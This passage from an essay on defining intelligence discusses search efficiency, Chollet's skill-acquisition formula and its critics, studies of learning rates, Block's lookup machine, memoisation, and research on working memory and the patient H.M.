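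The experiment is good evidence of stored information that guides later growth. It is weaker evidence of representation in Adams's sense, because a thermostat also stores a temperature that differs from the room's. K doesn't settle whether the stored information is a representation, and Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that a high K isn't automatically cognition in this richer sense.

Adams also holds that plants and bacteria respond inflexibly to their immediate surroundings. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo dispute this in *Are plants cognitive?*, arguing that experiments show plants behave like animals in many ways. This disagreement is easier to test than one about representation, because experimenters can change a plant's circumstances and see whether its response changes appropriately.

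Drawing on evolutionary biology, Carrie Figdor objects to the "freewheeling" way researchers attribute the same mental functions to very different organisms. Biologists identify a trait partly by its ancestry and physical form. The wings of birds and insects both produce flight, for example, but they evolved separately, so biologists don't treat them as the same trait. In her view, a function such as memory can't be separated from its history and physical basis either.

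Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that calling a cell cognitive is a claim about which research methods work on it, and that new discoveries should justify the claim. They add that anyone who calculates K has to state the organism's physical constraints and costs, and so can't ignore its biology. This answers the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't really answer the point about ancestry, because K is the same for two organisms with equal costs and baselines, however differently they evolved.

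### The organism or its ancestors

The amoeba inherited its ability to follow cyclic AMP to food, rather than working it out for itself. Its ancestors survived while many less successful variants died out. K counts the resources the amoeba uses on its present journey, but not those used in that earlier trial and error.

Simon compared problem-solving with evolution and noted that a problem-solver can avoid blind search by using feedback from its current attempts or experience of similar problems. He thought the closest equivalent of past experience in evolution was reproduction, which copies a successful design. The amoeba benefits from both feedback and past experience, because it responds to the chemical around it through an inherited mechanism. K combines the benefits of both in one number.

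The origin of an amoeba's method doesn't matter for predicting how quickly it will reach food, but it matters more if K is supposed to measure the amoeba's own intelligence. Chis-Ciure and Levin's verbal definition of intelligence is effective search "despite unforeseen obstacles", but the formula has no separate term for such obstacles, and the amoeba in their model doesn't meet any.

The flatworm is a better case, because its ancestors are unlikely to have encountered this concentration of barium. Even so, the worm may have inherited a general response to any disturbance of the electrical balance in its cells. Experimenters could test for this by exposing worms to unfamiliar poisons, only some of which disturb that balance. If the worms adapt quickly only to the poisons that disturb it, their success with barium probably owes more to inheritance than to a search of their own.

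## Learning: intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Search efficiency doesn't distinguish a method an organism inherited from one it worked out for itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) similarly criticizes tests of artificial intelligence that measure skill at tasks such as chess or video games, because a system can be skilled without being very intelligent. He proposes measuring how efficiently systems acquire skills instead.

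### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet says developers can "buy" skill for a system, for example by building in *priors*, the knowledge a system has before it meets a task. If an engineer solves an IQ test puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program will solve the puzzle, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet thinks the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write a proof.

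The other way is to supply training data. Chollet describes a system with a table that pairs situations from a video game with good responses. In a new situation, the system finds the most similar one in the table and responds in the same way. With unlimited data, the table could cover any video game closely enough for the system to play it well. But the system's ability to handle unfamiliar situations depends on its rule for judging similarity, and more data doesn't improve the rule. In 2019 Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of the time resembled this one. He cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a deep-learning system to drive.

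Chollet accepts that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because a strong player must have learned the game using abilities that would have helped with many other things. A chess program may have no such abilities. He uses this difference to explain the "AI effect", the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Some AI researchers complain that their critics keep changing the standard for intelligence, but Chollet replies that the intelligence was in the people who created the program.

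His argument shows that skill alone doesn't prove a machine is intelligent, though a skilful machine may still be. The argument also depends on developers having enough data or knowledge to give a machine the skill. When both are scarce, high skill is much better evidence of intelligence.

### Building the formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the tasks' "generalization difficulty".

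The *scope* is the set of tasks that the system can learn and that the evaluator values. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet doesn't think a single scale can cover all possible tasks, and he argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest round trip through a small number of points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest one than a simple rule based on always choosing the farthest point. He recommends a scope of tasks that matter to people.

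He also separates the *intelligent system* from the *skill program* it produces. In training, the system responds to situations, receives feedback and revises the program. In evaluation, the finished program responds to new situations without the system's help. When a neural network learns a game, for example, the training algorithm is part of the system, and the trained network is the skill program.

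The formula measures knowledge by the length of programs. H(s) is the Kolmogorov complexity of s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it has t as an input. Let S be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and I₀ the system before training. The system's priors are then:

P = (H(S) − H(S | I₀)) / H(S)

P is the share of the solution that the system has at the start. Knowledge unrelated to the task barely affects P.

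Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training:

E = Σ (H(S | Iₜ) − H(S | Iₜ, dₜ)) / H(S)

Iₜ is the system at step t, and dₜ is the data it receives at that step. Each term in the sum is how much the new data shortens the missing part of the solution. Repeating something the system has already absorbed adds nothing to E. If the system forgets something and relearns it, that information counts twice.

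Generalization difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond what training required:

GD = H(S | R, I₀) / H(S)

R is the shortest program that would have done best in training. GD is the share of S that is still missing when R and the initial system are both available. (Chollet's text describes GD as the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)

Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labeled "true". A very short program gets both right by labeling only numbers above zero "true". The next point, at −0.1, is also "true", so the program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

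This seems to conflict with Occam's razor, as Chollet acknowledges. He answers that the shortest program for past situations discards anything those situations didn't require, including information that might be useful later. That is possible, but his example doesn't show that longer programs generalise better. If the third point had been "false", the short program would have been right and the longer one wrong.

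With the notation simplified, the whole formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the required level of skill, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a *curriculum*, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system to the required skill, so a system that often fails to reach it scores lower. A second version uses the highest skill the system can reach instead of a fixed requirement.

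### Two learners and a preloaded machine

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Three systems all reach a skill of 0.9 on every curriculum, and the evaluator gives the task a value of 1. (All the figures are invented.)

The quick learner starts with 200 bits of the solution, takes in the other 800 and forgets nothing. The slow learner starts with 500 bits but forgets half of what it takes in, so it needs 1,000 bits of experience to gain the 500 it lacks. The preloaded machine has the whole solution from the start.

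| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Preloaded machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Experience (E) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Score, at a skill of 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0 |

The three would score the same on a test of skill. By Chollet's formula, the quick learner is 2.5 times as intelligent as the slow one, and the preloaded machine has no intelligence at this task. If the quick learner reached the required skill on only half of its curricula, its score would fall to 0.225.

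Priors lower a score by increasing P and usually also by reducing GD. If the slow learner forgot nothing, it would need only 500 bits of experience, and its P and E would add up to 1, the same as the quick learner's. But it would still score only 0.27, because its initial knowledge leaves it less to work out. So the formula can give a lower score to a system that learns just as well but knew more to begin with.

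### The terms that nobody can compute

An evaluator chooses ω and θ, and can train a system repeatedly to estimate how often it succeeds. But P, E and GD, like universal intelligence, depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024), a dialogue between the logician Yuri Gurevich and a former student, adds that no program can even approximate Kolmogorov complexity to within a fixed margin of error.

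Gurevich also shows that GD depends heavily on the programming language. Suppose the two lengths in the GD ratio are 1 and 100 bits, so GD is 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, the lengths become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100 bits, and GD is almost 1. Chollet had noted that changing the language changes complexity by at most a constant, but the constant doesn't cancel in a ratio.

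In the same padded language, the three systems above would score about 900, 600 and 900. The preloaded machine would beat the slow learner and nearly match the quick one. The extra million bits cancel out of the differences that measure priors and experience but remain in the numerator of GD. Nobody would choose such a language, and Gurevich accepts that one could settle on a language with as little built-in information as possible. Someone still has to choose that language, as with the reference machine for universal intelligence.

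Gurevich doesn't think the approach needs this mathematics. He notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it, and suggests treating it as inspiration. Chollet himself calls it "generally impractical" to quantify prior knowledge fully, and recommends comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks and have similar priors. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience, on average, to reach a fixed level of skill. This method leaves many pairs of systems unranked, as Yudkowsky's partial ordering does, but it avoids the double penalty for priors.

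To compare machines with people, Chollet suggests allowing only the knowledge that people seem to be born with. Drawing on developmental psychology, he lists four kinds:

- objects hold together and persist
- some objects are agents with goals
- small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted
- space has basic geometry, such as distance and the difference between inside and outside.

He designed a set of puzzles called ARC around these four. He acknowledges that psychologists haven't established the exact list.

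### What Wang and Woodrow add

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, meaning that the system has limited processing power and storage, has to work in real time, and may face tasks its designers didn't foresee.

Chollet's formula accounts for a shortage of knowledge but not of resources. Two systems that learn a task from the same ten examples get the same score, even if one takes a second and the other a year. Chollet says the formula could be extended to include computation, time, energy and risk, but he left them out because he thought efficient use of information was the most useful target for AI research. Under Wang's definition, a system that would succeed only with unlimited time isn't showing intelligence.

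Wang's definition also doesn't require a particular level of skill. A system that adapts sensibly to a very hard task but never masters it can still be intelligent under it, while in Chollet's fixed-skill version the system gets no credit for that task. But Wang's definition doesn't measure how much better one system is than another, which Chollet's is meant to do.

Herbert Woodrow's phrase "the capacity to acquire capacity" leaves out how much time or other resources the acquiring takes. Someone who needs ten years to become a good surgeon has acquired the same capacity as someone who needs five. The phrase is therefore a poor measure of efficiency, but it includes what a person could eventually become. Chollet calls the highest skill a system can reach on a task its *potential*. He treats potential as separate from intelligence, although his second formula includes it.

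The phrase can also cover learning how to learn. A student who discovers how to take good notes gains an ability that will help with later subjects. Chollet's basic formula doesn't count this because, for simplicity, it assumes that the system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge. He says one could extend the formula to a lifetime of learning.

### Do more intelligent people learn faster?

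If intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, we might expect people who do well on intelligence tests to learn faster, an expectation that experiments can check. Gagné (1967), in *Learning and Individual Differences*, wrote that what intelligence tests measure can be called learning ability only "by arbitrary definition". He thought intelligence testing had overshadowed research into how people differ in learning.

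Woodrow's own data did not support the link. In *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice* (Woodrow, 1938), 56 people practised seven tasks for 39 days: adding rows of numbers, solving anagrams, copying patterns of spots from memory, replacing letters with digits, estimating lengths, crossing out vowels according to a set of rules, and drawing small "gates" as fast as they could. They also took several intelligence tests. To make the results more reliable, Woodrow averaged scores over the first few days and over the last few.

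People improved a great deal, with the average score rising from 47 to 86 for adding and from 34 to 51 for anagrams. Woodrow then used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between many scores. One factor resembled general intelligence. Its correlation with improvement was between −0.21 and 0.01 for six of the tasks, and 0.35 for crossing out vowels. He thought only the last correlation could possibly be significant, and he found no factor common to improvement in all seven tasks. This matters for Chollet's definition because, if people who learn one task quickly are often slow at another, their average depends heavily on which tasks are in the scope.

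Woodrow urged caution because the sample was small. He also worried about his units, since an increase from 90 to 95 correct answers may represent more or less learning than an increase from 40 to 45. He expected a better scale to change his conclusions about gains considerably. The tasks were also repetitive. Someone who adds numbers every day for 39 days meets little that is new, and Chollet's formula gives little weight to such tasks. The study is therefore better evidence that test scores don't predict gains from drill than that they don't predict learning in general.

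Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues (2023) studied learning on a much larger scale in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. The sample included more than 6,000 students, according to the writer Scott Young (2024). The Mathematical Association of America reports that the data covered 1.3 million interactions with 27 online learning systems, at levels from elementary school to college. The systems tell students at once whether an answer is right and give them hints when it is wrong.

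Koedinger and colleagues fitted a model that, in simplified form, is:

log odds of a correct answer = student's start + skill's start + (student's rate + skill's rate) × earlier attempts

The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The model gives each student a starting level and a learning rate, after allowing for some skills being easier than others.

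Students in the lower half started at about 55% correct, and those in the upper half at about 75%. But both groups learned at similar rates, typically about 0.1 log odds (2.5 percentage points) per attempt. At that rate, a student who starts at 55% needs about 12 attempts to reach 80%, and one who starts at 75% needs about 3. An observer who saw only the number of attempts might think the second student learned four times as fast.

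Two later studies with the same kind of data reached similar results. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found strong support for the original result in a large and varied sample. All three worked for Carnegie Learning, an educational software company. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analysed more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students' initial knowledge varied widely, but their learning rate was almost unrelated to how much mathematics they had studied.

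### The dispute over learning rates

The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner* quoted Koedinger as saying that students are "making progress at the same rates". Justin Skycak, in *Learning Rate Differences Exist*, argues that the data show that their rates differ. Koedinger and colleagues reported that students at the 75th percentile gained accuracy 1.5 times as fast as those at the 25th. Skycak says the ratio is two when learning is measured in log odds.

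He prefers log odds because accuracy is harder to improve when it is already high. For example, going from 50% to 60% correct is a gain of 0.41 log odds, while going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75. Woodrow had the same worry about units. A twofold difference between fairly ordinary students hardly seems an astonishing similarity, although the difference per attempt is small compared with the gap in starting levels.

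Skycak also objects, in *Critique of Paper*, that the method ignores anything students learn before they start practising. Suppose two students know nothing about fractions and read the same lesson. One understands most of it and gets 75% of the first problems right, while the other gets 55%. If each then gains 0.1 log odds per attempt, the model gives them the same learning rate. The first student's quick grasp of the lesson counts as initial knowledge, so in Chollet's terms the model treats experience (the lesson) as priors.

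The estimates also depend on which attempts the analysis includes. When researchers fit the same model to the same 27 datasets using different amounts of each student's practice, the estimated spread in initial knowledge stays about the same, but the estimated spread in learning rates can more than double.

A fairer comparison would give people the same opportunities from the beginning. Jensen (1977), an intelligence researcher, imagined a genius like Newton on an island with an ordinary companion. After they had explored for the same length of time, Newton would notice that they had learned different amounts about the island and would come up with the idea of "ability" to explain the difference. This is the right kind of evidence, but the example is imaginary. Students who begin a course with more knowledge may have learned faster in the past or had better teaching, and data from the course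 alone can't show which.

The studies show that gains from guided practice vary much less than starting levels do. They provide less evidence about the ability Chollet has in mind, which is to go well beyond a few examples without hints from a program after every mistake.

### Rates that change with practice

Even one person's learning rate is not a single number. Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that errors tend to fall according to a power law, which *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* gives as:

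Y = aX^(−b)

In the equation Y = aX^(−b), Y is the error rate, X is the number of trials, a reflects the difficulty of the skill, and b is the learning rate. If a is 40% and b is 0.5, the error rate is 40% at the first trial, 20% at the fourth, 10% at the 16th and 5% at the 64th. The fall from 40% to 20% takes three trials, while the fall from 10% to 5% takes 48. If learning is measured by the drop in error rate per trial, anyone measured late in practice will seem to be a slow learner.

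Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that defining intelligence as learning efficiency wrongly assumes that the rate of learning is constant. In Chen's example, student A learns the first 90% of a subject faster than student B, but then slows down, and B learns faster from that point on. If A takes 5 hours to reach 90% and 25 hours to reach 95%, while B takes 10 hours and 15 hours, it isn't clear which of them is more intelligent.

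Chollet's definition doesn't assume a constant rate, because it compares systems by the total experience they need to reach a fixed level of skill. If we use hours as a measure of experience, student A is more efficient at reaching 90% skill, and student B is more efficient at reaching 95%. Chollet calls the choice of level subjective, so Chen is right that there is no single answer to which student learns more efficiently.

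Chen misreads Chollet in some of his other criticisms. He says Chollet assumes unlimited data and computing resources, but Chollet regards unlimited data as a way to fake intelligence. Chen also objects that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items quickly, and so would count as far more intelligent than people by Chollet's measure. But a task that needs only memorised training answers has no generalization difficulty, so it adds nothing to a system's score.

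His objection about age is harder to answer. He cites research showing that children learn better than adults, which would mean that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet could reply that adults often have better learning strategies, which he counts as part of intelligence and not as priors to control for. But he concedes that the line between a learning strategy and knowledge of the world is subjective. If children still learn more from the same experience after allowing for what adults already know, they are more intelligent by Chollet's definition, at least over those tasks.

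### The expert who has stopped learning

Suppose an engineer has spent 30 years learning to design bridges and can no longer learn anything new, but is still the best bridge designer in the country. Most people would call her highly intelligent. Yet if intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, she seems to have no intelligence left.

Chollet comes closest to answering this when he discusses a system that can do a task from the start. The task has very low generalization difficulty for such a system, so the system "would score poorly". He accepts this result because he sees skill as something intelligence produces. The engineer's skill is still evidence that she was once good at learning, since she had to learn how to design bridges.

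Her score therefore depends on when the measurement starts. If it starts at her birth, her 30 years of study count as experience, and she may score well. If it starts today, everything she has learned counts as priors, and she scores close to zero. Neither starting point is wrong, but an employer would want to know what she can do today, and a score measured from today misses most of that.

The case is harder if the site is unlike any she has seen, with unstable ground and a fast tidal river. She works out a design that nobody taught her, and by the next day she has forgotten how she did it. Working out the design seems to show intelligence, even though she acquired no lasting skill.

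Chollet's framework allows two descriptions of what she did. A skill program can adapt to new situations within its task and keep track of information while it works, so her design could be the output of an old skill. But Chollet also says that when people are tested in real life, the whole intelligent system takes part and adapts its understanding as it goes. On that description, she learned something about the site and used it, although she didn't retain it. The first description applies if the evaluator treats all bridge design as one task, and the second applies if each unusual site counts as a new task.

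## Memory: stored answers, stored methods and what they cost

The engineer who forgets her bridge design by the next day still used memory to produce it. While she worked, she kept track of the ideas she had rejected and drew on methods she had learned over 30 years. But if the same site came up again, she would have to solve the problem again.

Psychologists distinguish *working memory*, the information someone keeps available while doing a task, from *long-term memory*, which remains after the task ends. In problem-solving, memory can hold a record of what the agent has tried, answers to problems, or methods for solving them. Stored information takes up space, and finding it again takes time.

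### Memory in the definitions

Of the definitions in Legg and Hutter's catalogue, Humphreys's is the most explicit about memory, because it includes both storage and retrieval. It also requires using what is stored in new contexts, so remembering a lock's code and opening the same lock again doesn't qualify.

Other entries use memory differently. N. E. Haggerty lists it as a component of intelligence, along with sensation, imagination and reasoning. D. K. Simonton includes it among the capacities that help people adapt to many environments. Many more entries don't mention memory but depend on it. Dearborn's definition, for example, requires the ability to profit by experience, which nobody could do without retaining something from it.

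Humphreys (1994) repeats his 1971 definition of intelligence as a person's acquired repertoire of intellectual skills and knowledge, which makes what a person has stored part of intelligence itself. Jensen (1994), in *Humphreys's "Behavioral Repertoire" an Epiphenomenon of g*, disagreed. As his title indicates, he regarded the repertoire as a by-product of *g*, the general factor psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. An engineer who can no longer learn is still highly intelligent by Humphreys's definition, because she still has her repertoire, whereas on Jensen's view that repertoire is only evidence of the ability that produced it.

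In *What is Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Alona Fyshe (2025) argues that an AI without memory can't be intelligent, even if it reacts to its environment in complex ways. But memory alone isn't enough. Wikipedia stores a huge amount of information and can be searched efficiently, yet it can't learn from that information to perform a task. Fyshe therefore also requires learning, generalisation to new examples, and the ability to adapt to new tasks.

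### The lock with a memory

On the four-dial lock, never repeating a code cuts the average number of tries from 10,000 to about 5,000, which raises K, the measure of search efficiency, from 0 to 0.30.

A record helps because the lock looks the same after 5,000 wrong codes as it does after one. After one failure, each untried code has a 1 in 9,999 chance of being right. After 5,000 failures, the chance is 1 in 5,000, but an agent can use this only if it has a record of which codes it has tried. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes memory in general as a way of keeping track of whatever an agent must know about the past to predict or control the future.

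An agent that tries a lock's 10,000 codes in random order has to remember which ones it has used to avoid repeating them. An agent with no memory of its own can avoid repeats by always adding 1 to the number on the dials, provided nobody else touches them. Fyshe would be right not to call this agent intelligent, but the example shows that memory can be outside the agent, as when a mathematician works on paper.

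An agent that already knows the code needs one try, which gives a K of 4. If the dials click, an agent that knows to listen for the clicks needs 22 tries. The table gives the average number of tries per opening over 100 openings, for agents that never repeat a code during a search.

| What the agent remembers between openings | Same code each time | New code each time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,000 | 5,000 |
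| The last code | 51 | 5,000 |
| The click method | 22 | 22 |
| Both | 1.21 | 22 |

The average of 1.21 comes from 22 tries for the first opening and one for each of the other 99. If the code changes at random, the old one is no better than any other guess, and only the method helps. If the code stays the same, which memory helps more depends on the number of openings. The agent that remembers only the code needs many tries to find it the first time, but by the 239th opening its average is lower than that of the agent that remembers only the method.

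A stored answer is therefore the most efficient at the moment of use but the weakest evidence of intelligence, because the agent may have read the code on a slip of paper. A stored method, such as listening for clicks, is better evidence because it works on codes the agent has never met, although somebody else may have taught the agent that method.

### Block's lookup machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that takes all its answers from storage. He was criticising a definition based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under the definition, intelligence in conversation is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block's machine would work as follows:

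1. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite.
2. The judge types a remark. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence.
3. The judge replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

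Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He thought a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems could still have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it.

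In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. Block had considered one possible failing of this kind, that the machine couldn't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished. He answered that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

A more obvious reply is that the machine is too big to exist. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. Arranging them as a tree saves a great deal of space, because conversations with the same opening share one copy of it. But if the judge makes 50 of the 100 remarks and the machine stores one reply to each possibility, the tree still has 10^750 branches. By the judge's sixth remark,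 it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is criticising a claim about what intelligence means. His reply works against a definition that mentions only behaviour, but it is less convincing against one that counts resources. A person can hold the same conversation with a brain weighing about 1.4 kilograms, so dividing results by resources would give the machine a score close to zero.

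Block discusses a related amendment, based on Newell and Simon's view that intelligence prevents the exponential growth of search. He calls it ad hoc and also raises a dilemma. If an intelligent system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify, but if it has to avoid that growth completely, people might not. Neither objection weakens Yudkowsky's definition much. He counted resources for an independent reason, to explain why natural selection isn't a genius. Efficiency is also a matter of degree, so the definition doesn't need a line between postponing exponential growth and avoiding it.

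The machine's size lowers its measured efficiency only if storage is one of the resources measured. If its memory is organized as a tree, the machine follows one branch per remark, so it could score as extremely efficient on a measure based on the number of steps.

The size of a lookup table is also no objection when the problem is small. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, and a phone can easily store the best move in each. Chess players use tables that give the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces, of which there are more than 400 trillion. These tables are efficient, but each works only for its own game. To exclude lookup tables, a definition must therefore require both range, which excludes the small ones, and efficiency, which excludes the enormous ones.

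Block could still claim to be partly right, because if storage inside the machine affects its score, then intelligence depends on more than outward behaviour, which was his main point. He also imagined a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movement of every particle in the person's body. Block thought this computer had no intelligence at all, but an efficiency measure would give it a score above zero, though presumably a lower one than the person's.

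### Memory as saved computation

A stored answer seems less like cheating if the agent worked it out itself and stored it to avoid repeating the work. Computer scientists call this *memoisation*, where a program saves the result of a calculation the first time and looks it up afterwards. Course notes from the National University of Singapore (NUS) illustrate it with factorials. Once a program has multiplied the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and saved each intermediate result, it can give the product of the numbers from 1 to 9 without multiplying again.

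Memoisation can also save work within a single problem. In the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it. A simple program finds the 10th number by working out the 9th and 8th separately. But working out the 9th also requires the 8th, so the program calculates the 8th twice, and it calculates earlier numbers even more often.

| Fibonacci number | Additions without memoisation | Additions with memoisation |
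|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 9 |
| 20 | 10,945 | 19 |
| 30 | 1,346,268 | 29 |
| 40 | 165,580,140 | 39 |

A program that starts from 0 and 1 and works upwards also needs only 39 additions to reach number 40, and it needs to store only the latest two numbers. Keeping the whole list is worthwhile only if someone will want the other numbers later.

The savings are often smaller in practice. *Sensitive and error-tolerant annotation of protein-coding DNA with BATH* describes software that searches DNA for sequences that code for proteins. Allowing for errors that shift how a sequence is read would take more than 3.6 times as many calculations as the standard method. Saving and reusing repeated results reduces this to 1.6 times.

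Dasgupta and Gershman (2021), in *Memory as a Computational Resource*, apply the same idea to people. They argue that most everyday computations are very demanding, and that people cope with limited resources partly by reusing earlier work. Their review covers mental arithmetic, mental imagery, planning and probabilistic inference (judging how likely things are). For example, someone who remembers that 12 × 12 is 144 can find 12 × 13 by adding 12. In experiments on probabilistic inference, people answered two related questions about a scene, and their second answers depended systematically on how the first question was structured, which suggests that they reused some of their reasoning.

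Dasgupta and Gershman also discuss *amortisation*, in which a system learns one rule that gives approximate answers to a whole class of problems. A locksmith who has seen a thousand customers' codes might learn to guess a new customer's code from a birthday and a house number. As *Everything Is Prediction* explains, the system does the work of learning the rule once, and each answer then takes almost no work. The disadvantage is the *amortisation gap*, the accuracy lost by using one rule for every case. *Hybrid predictive coding* traces the gap to the rule's parameters, which fit the whole collection of cases instead of each one.

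Amortisation blurs the distinction between stored answers and stored methods. The locksmith's guess is available at once, like a stored answer, but the rule that produces it also works for new customers, like a stored method.

People can also reuse whole strategies. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, taught 38 people the best solutions to a set of tasks and then gave them new ones. People reused their earlier solutions selectively, depending on the rewards. This fitted a model in which the brain stores what each strategy usually leads to and recalculates its value when the rewards change. Suppose a forager knows two paths, one past three apple trees and another past one apple tree and four nut trees. If an apple tree is worth $1 today and a nut tree $2, the paths are worth $3 and $9, and the forager can choose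 between them without exploring again. But this method can't find a better path that the forager has never taken.

### When it is better to start again

Storing an answer saves work only if finding it again takes less work than recomputing it. Suppose a locksmith takes five seconds to enter a code, so opening a clicking lock takes 110 seconds on average. The locksmith also has an unsorted notebook with the codes of 10,000 locks and can read one line per second. Finding the right line takes about 83 minutes on average, so listening for clicks is much quicker. The notebook saves time only if it lists fewer than about 200 locks. If it were sorted by serial number, the locksmith could halve the remaining list with each look and find any lock in 14 looks or fewer.

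Recalculating an answer can also be better than storing it when memory is scarcer than time. *AMYTISS*, a software tool for designing automatic controllers, has a mode that calculates probabilities as they are needed instead of storing them in a large table. This greatly reduces the memory required, but the calculations must be repeated at every time step.

A stored solution can also be wrong for the present problem. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* considers a system that starts with fast, amortised judgements and refines them with slower computation. This refinement should help most when a situation is new, an object is partly hidden, the image is noisy or accuracy is especially important, but the system needs enough time and energy to do it.

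The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942) how a practised method can mislead. He asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. In the first problems, the solution was to fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, this leaves 100. People then had to measure 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The old method works, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is much simpler. Most people who had practised the old method kept using it, while people without the practice usually found the short one. When the jars held 28, 76 and 3 units and the target was 25, the old method no longer worked, and many of the practised group did not see that they could subtract 3 from 28.

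A larger memory doesn't always make an agent a better problem-solver. The agent also has to recognise when a stored method applies, and a test that only repeats familiar problems won't show whether the agent can.

### Working memory and reasoning

In a typical test of working-memory capacity, people check a series of sums while remembering a word shown after each one. In a typical test of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they choose the pattern that completes a grid. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the other, but researchers disagree about how strong the relationship is.

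In *Reasoning Ability Is (Little More Than) Working-Memory Capacity?!* (1990), Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal reported correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between reasoning ability and working-memory capacity, from four studies with more than 2,000 people in total. In *Working Memory and Intelligence: The Same or Different Constructs?* (2005), Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle combined 86 samples and estimated a lower correlation, 0.48, between working memory and general intelligence. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share, so the 2005 estimate implies about 23%, and the 1990 estimates imply between 64% and 81%.

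Two replies appeared in the same year. Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway reanalysed 14 datasets covering more than 3,100 young adults and found a median correlation of 0.72. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues reanalysed Ackerman's own data and found a correlation of 0.85. Most of the disagreement is about method. Ackerman and colleagues averaged correlations between individual tests, after correcting for measurement error. Their critics compared what several memory tests have in common with what several reasoning tests have in common, which reduces the effect of skills that matter for only one test, such as being quick at sums. The critics' method seems better for studying general capacities, but the two capacities aren't identical even if the correlation is 0.85.

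The correlation also doesn't show that a larger working memory causes better reasoning, since something else, such as control of attention, could improve both. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on working-memory training in 2016. They found no convincing evidence that the training improves reasoning when the comparison group also does some kind of training. People may have become better at the exercises without enlarging their working memory, so this result is only weak evidence against a causal link.

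The correlation gives reason to expect that people with more working memory will solve unfamiliar problems better. Legg and Hutter's framework would still not count working memory separately, just as it doesn't count learning separately. The correlation also doesn't necessarily apply to machines. A phone can hold millions of digits without error, but that doesn't make it good at reasoning.

### The patient H.M.

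In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. Molaison, known to researchers as H.M. until his death in 2008, could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. When the psychologist Brenda Milner tested him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, but he scored 67 on a memory scale with an average of 100. Scoville and Milner reported the case in *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957).

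H.M.'s result shows that someone can do well on a standard intelligence test without forming new long-term memories of facts and events. Such a test mostly consists of separate problems that people solve on the spot, and H.M. could still hold information in mind for as long as he kept attending to it. The rise in his IQ doesn't mean that the surgery made him more intelligent, because he was also having fewer serious seizures and had taken an intelligence test before.

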